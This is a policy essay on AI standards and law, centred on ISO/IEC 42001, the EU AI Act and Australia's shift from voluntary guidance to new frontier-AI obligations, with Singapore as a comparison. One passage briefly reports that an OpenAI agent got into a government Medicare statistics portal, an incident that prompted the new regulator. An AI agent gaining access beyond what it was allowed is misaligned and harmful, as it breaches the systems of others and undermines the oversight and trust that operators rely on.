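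Reading the finished standards usually costs money as well. A Slovenian standards site sells EN 18286, listed as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), as a PDF. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the European Commission (2024) has acknowledged that people may be able to obtain them by requesting access to documents. The ruling concerned harmonised standards, so it does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001. A small company that needs a harmonised standard quickly will probably still buy it.

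### Frontier models and the gap between research and practice

Jacquet dislikes laws that use a numerical threshold to define frontier models, the most capable AI models, because the technology will outgrow the threshold. The AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training. It treats a general-purpose model above that level as posing systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. More models cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, and better training methods let capable models stay below it.

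A numerical threshold has the advantage of letting developers work out before training whether the rule will apply to them. The Act also makes some allowance for Jacquet's concern by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new statute and designate a model that falls below it.

Frontier developers have no harmonised standards to rely on so far. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not give them the presumption of conformity.

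Jacquet also sees a gap between frontier safety research, including the work of government safety institutes, and companies' everyday risk management. In her interview with Technology and Security, she gave the example of child sexual abuse material. Researchers study how to limit what models can do with it, and risk managers need to understand that research by the time the models reach their companies.

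Her example has become more urgent because, since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned companies from marketing systems for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amending regulation mentions training models to refuse requests and filtering their output, and ties adequacy to the state of the art. Compliance officers therefore have to know the state of the art, but the Commission's request for standards on high-risk systems does not cover this ban.

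A standard might not be enough. Luis Aranda, an OECD economist whom White quotes, said standards show what good looks like, but "they don't tell you how to measure good." Safety researchers have some measures, such as the share of misuse attempts that get past a model's safeguards. Risk managers could start using those without waiting for JTC 21.

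## One standard under different national laws: Australia and Singapore

The presumption of conformity helps a company only with EU law, but Jacquet is just as interested in companies that work in several countries. She expects each country to keep its own AI law, so she wants governments to agree on the key controls without changing their statutes.

Jacquet has compliance teams in mind. In the interview with Technology and Security, she said companies already have to manage three big blocks of rules, on cybersecurity, data and AI, and she had seen in her privacy work how hard it is to reconcile different countries' laws. In *Navigating diverse global AI regulation*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin considers a consistent international approach unlikely because values, priorities and legal frameworks differ, but regards interoperability as especially important for Australia if it wants to encourage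 investment.

### What Australia and Singapore share

Jacquet's main example is Australia and Singapore, which have different AI rules but the same standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Standards Australia (2024) announced its adoption of the standard on 16 February 2024, about two months after the international text came out. Singapore's edition has 2024 in its name, but RIMAS, the country's association of risk managers, dates the launch to 19 February 2025 in *Singapore Standard ISO / IEC 42001*. That date fits Jacquet's memory of a joint session between the two countries that month.

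Jacquet also said that Australia was the first country to adopt the standard, which is harder to confirm. The 2024 announcement describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first standard of its kind, but doesn't describe Australia as the first country to adopt it. Jacquet may have meant first in the region, but her argument doesn't depend on Australia being first.

Besides reprinting the text, Singapore set up a programme to accredit firms that certify companies against the standard. The Singapore Accreditation Council began accepting applications from these firms two days before the launch. According to its *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025), the council assesses them against the general international rules for certifiers of management systems and against ISO/IEC 42006, which was then a final draft. In November 2025, RIMAS and IMDA, the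 government agency for digital industries, led a first government-wide workshop on the standard.

Jacquet concludes that Australia and Singapore now agree on the key controls, which slightly overstates their agreement. They share a list of controls and a process for choosing among them, but a certified company can leave out a listed control if it records why.

### One company in two countries

Suppose an Australian online travel agency runs an AI chatbot, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and opens a branch in Singapore. It can use most of its existing internal policies, procedures and records there, including its AI policy, its procedures for testing the chatbot and vetting suppliers, and its logs. An auditor in Singapore would ask for the same kinds of records. A Singaporean bank that wanted to book staff travel through the agency would also recognise them if it used the standard itself.

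Some of the contents would have to change, because the agency assessed the chatbot's impact on Australian customers and now needs to know how well the chatbot handles Malay or Tamil.

The legal duties change as well. Suppose a fault in the chatbot exposes thousands of customers' bookings. Under Australia's Privacy Act, the agency has up to 30 days to assess whether a suspected breach is serious enough to report. If it is, the agency must notify the regulator as soon as practicable. Under Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, the agency has three days to notify the regulator once it concludes that the breach is notifiable. If the agency used its Australian timetable in Singapore, it could follow its certified procedure and still break the law. A good auditor should notice if nobody has looked up the Singaporean deadline, but can't rule on Singaporean law.

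*Global AI regulation is spreading quickly. How can leaders get ready?*, a policy brief from the Australian National University, suggests that standards like ISO/IEC 42001 offer a "one-stop regulation shop". The travel agency would still need to meet at least two other sets of requirements.

The agency should also check whether its new customers will accept its certificate. The Singapore Accreditation Council launched a programme for certifiers that apply to it, but did not promise in its announcement to recognise certificates from certifiers accredited elsewhere. But while certification remains voluntary, the bank can accept any certificate it trusts.

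### Why trade law favours international standards

Trade law gives governments a reason to use international standards when they write binding rules. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that regulates products must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety. A rule that serves such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

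Peru won a case against the EU on this basis in 2002. The EU allowed companies to sell only one species, found mainly in European waters, as preserved "sardines". A voluntary international food standard allowed related species under names such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU should have used that standard as a basis for its rule. The standard was still voluntary for fish canners, but the EU needed a good reason to depart from it.

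This agreement applies less clearly to AI than to fish. It covers goods, so it would apply to rules for a medical device with AI inside, but a chatbot that people use over the internet is more likely to count as a service. The WTO's agreement on services contains a weaker obligation, to take international standards into account. ISO/IEC 42001 also concerns how an organisation manages itself, whereas the rule that Peru relied on concerns products. SC 42's standards on testing AI systems would probably be easier to defend as "relevant" in a dispute. Trade law therefore supports Jacquet's general argument more than it supports her favourite example.

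### Shaping standards and taking them

The sardine case also suggests a reason for Australians to help draft international standards, as Jacquet wants them to. A country that stays away may later have to justify departing from a text that others wrote. Jacquet, who told Technology and Security that Australia "cannot be a taker, we need to shape", gives more practical reasons: AI supply chains and data cross borders, so foreign rules and practices reach Australian companies anyway.

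Standards Australia's discussion paper *Developing Standards for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called standards "an adaptive form of regulation". A roadmap subtitled *Making Australia's Voice Heard* followed in 2020. As summarised in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), the roadmap recommended that more sectors of the economy and society join IT-043, the committee that Jacquet chairs. It also recommended that Australians with concerns about inclusion work through IT-043 on an international management-system standard for AI, which could then lead to certification. Finally, it proposed a hub for testing more agile ways of making standards.

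ISO/IEC 42001 is the kind of standard the roadmap asked for, and Jacquet says Australians shaped it. It is hard to tell how much, because experts from more than 50 countries worked on it. A list of the changes that IT-043 proposed and SC 42 accepted would be better evidence than Australia's participation.

Jacquet has continued to make the case in the region. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, describes an event where she spoke on a panel about standards for the region with people from IMDA and South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

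Like Jacquet, a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, warns that Australia risks becoming a "policy-taker", but it attributes the risk to Australia putting off its own AI law while the EU, Singapore and others press ahead. An AI law and a vote in SC 42 can work together. The law can compel a foreign developer to change what it does in Australia, which the vote can't do, and the vote gives Australia some influence over what companies do everywhere else.

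### Does voluntary guidance replace law?

Critics of voluntary standards often worry that governments will use them as an excuse not to legislate. Australia is a useful test because its government seemed about to legislate as well in September 2024, when it published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the guardrails would cover subjects including risk management, testing, human oversight, ways to challenge decisions, and conformity assessment.

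This was close to Jacquet's model, which puts duties in law and the detail elsewhere. Johnson Winter Slattery (2024), another law firm, explained that the government intended the guardrails to align with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and to be interoperable with the EU AI Act and a proposed Canadian law. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended parliament. This slightly supports Jacquet's position, since a published standard is safer to align with than another country's draft law.

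Only the voluntary half of the plan went ahead. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* records that on 21 October 2025 the government published the Guidance for AI Adoption, simpler advice with six essential practices. The National AI Plan, published in December, did not mention the guardrails, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It relied on existing law instead. Its safety chapter, the department's *Keep Australians safe*, makes every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms, and promises targeted laws where needed.

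Voluntary guidance therefore took the place of legislation, at least for a while, though it probably wasn't the reason the government held back. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* attributes the change to worries about productivity and to the example of Britain and the United States, which had turned away from detailed AI laws. Still, having guidance to point to must have made it easier for the government to drop the guardrails.

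The government changed direction again in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese and two of his ministers, Ayres and Charlton, announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI" that they expected to put into law early in 2027. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. Companies would need artists' permission to train AI on Australian creative work. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft the standards.

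Ministers soon added a list of AI safety priorities. The Attorney-General's Department describes a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies responsible for building in safety. It also describes work on privacy, workplaces and consumer law. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, welcomed the renewed energy but pointed out that most were old initiatives the government had neglected for months or years.

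The name "Australian Standards for AI" is unfortunate because "Australian Standards" normally refers to Standards Australia's documents. Those are only "sometimes made compulsory by regulation", according to a University of Queensland glossary (2025). The new "standards" will be compulsory from the start and, like the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, come from the government rather than a consensus process.

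### What the November plan leaves for standards to do

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that the company wrote to a generic public inbox. The government commissioned a review and, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), has accepted all 18 recommendations.

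On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator for frontier AI companies and six new obligations, which will go into the same legislation. As So lists them, companies must:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
- allow independent assessment of their models
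- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and rules change with the technology

The regulator will be able to impose penalties, but as of 10 November the government had not said how large they would be, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

The breach showed a limit of voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 42001 includes incident reporting among its controls, but it leaves the company to work out whom to tell and how fast. A statute can name the recipient, set a deadline and punish a company that misses it. The government acted only after an embarrassing incident, the kind of backlash Jacquet had hoped early good practice would prevent.

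The new obligations still leave much for standards to define. A duty to reduce major risks doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or what result is good enough, and the regulator will need a source for that detail. The last obligation nearly restates Jacquet's argument that rules for AI must be able to evolve.

It may be too early for SC 42 to supply much of the detail on frontier models. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find considerable ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it. The regulator may have to rely on its own guidance until standards are ready. Jacquet gave her interview in March, before the government announced any of this, so her remarks are neither support for the new law nor criticism of it.

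### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Until the new law passes, most Australian companies have to work out what existing law requires of their AI. Following ISO/IEC 42001 gives them no presumption of compliance, but it can help where the legal test is whether a company took reasonable care.

Suppose the travel agency's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can cancel a trip for a full refund, and she loses $4,000 by relying on that answer. If she sues for negligence and the agency owed her a duty of care, the court will ask what a reasonable business would have done. Under the Civil Liability Act 2002, a New South Wales court must consider how likely the harm was, how serious it might be, how burdensome the precautions would have been, and the social value of the activity. The agency's records under ISO/IEC 42001 could show that it had foreseen wrong answers about refunds, tested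 for them, and checked the chatbot's answers after release.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The decision doesn't bind Australian courts, but an Australian judge could well ask whether a company had taken the same care.

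The standard can also help the customer. If the agency never monitored its chatbot, her lawyer could point to ISO/IEC 42001, which treats monitoring as a minimum, to show what careful companies do. That argument could work even if the agency had never claimed to follow the standard. The law firm Sparke Helmore notes that many people regard compliance with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard as best practice, so a claimant might use that document in the same way.

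A court can also decide that following a standard was not enough. If the agency's logs showed that the chatbot had been giving wrong answers about refunds for months, being certified to the standard would not help the agency much.

The protection does not extend to laws that a business can breach even when it has taken care. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits businesses from misleading customers, and a business can breach it by honest mistake. The customer could rely on that prohibition instead of negligence, and the agency's excellent testing records would not be a defence.

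The same law makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by safety defects in their goods, even if nobody was careless. Its definition of goods includes software. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect exists only because the goods complied with a mandatory standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so following it would not provide this defence.

### Could Australia borrow the European approach?

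In *What role for standards and assurance in regulating artificial intelligence in Australia?*, Fiona Haines, who studies regulation at the University of Melbourne, considers whether a European standards-based approach would be desirable in Australia. Jacquet would probably give a qualified yes, since she likes how Europe supports its laws with standards but dislikes having one AI law for every sector.

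*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that European standards gain legal effect only through official citation. Australia therefore could not get the same result just by adopting more standards. It would need a statute for the standards to support, officials who could review standards and reject bad ones, and a fallback for when standards were late, as Europe's have been.

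Australia would then have to choose which standards to recognise. ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious candidate, because companies could reuse the work they did to meet it in Singapore. But it lets each company set its own limits on risk, so a presumption based on it could protect a company that had set a very high limit. If Australia commissioned its own standard instead, as the EU did, it would give up some of the interoperability that Jacquet wants. It could reduce the loss by recognising European standards too, but it would then be adopting rules it had no vote on.

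A more modest arrangement would probably suit Australia better. Parliament could write the duties and any firm limits into law, and the regulator could list the standards it accepts as evidence on particular points. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, might count as evidence that a company has assigned responsibility and keeps proper records, but not that its chatbot is accurate. Companies could reuse most of their compliance work abroad, and courts could still decide that a certified company had not done enough.
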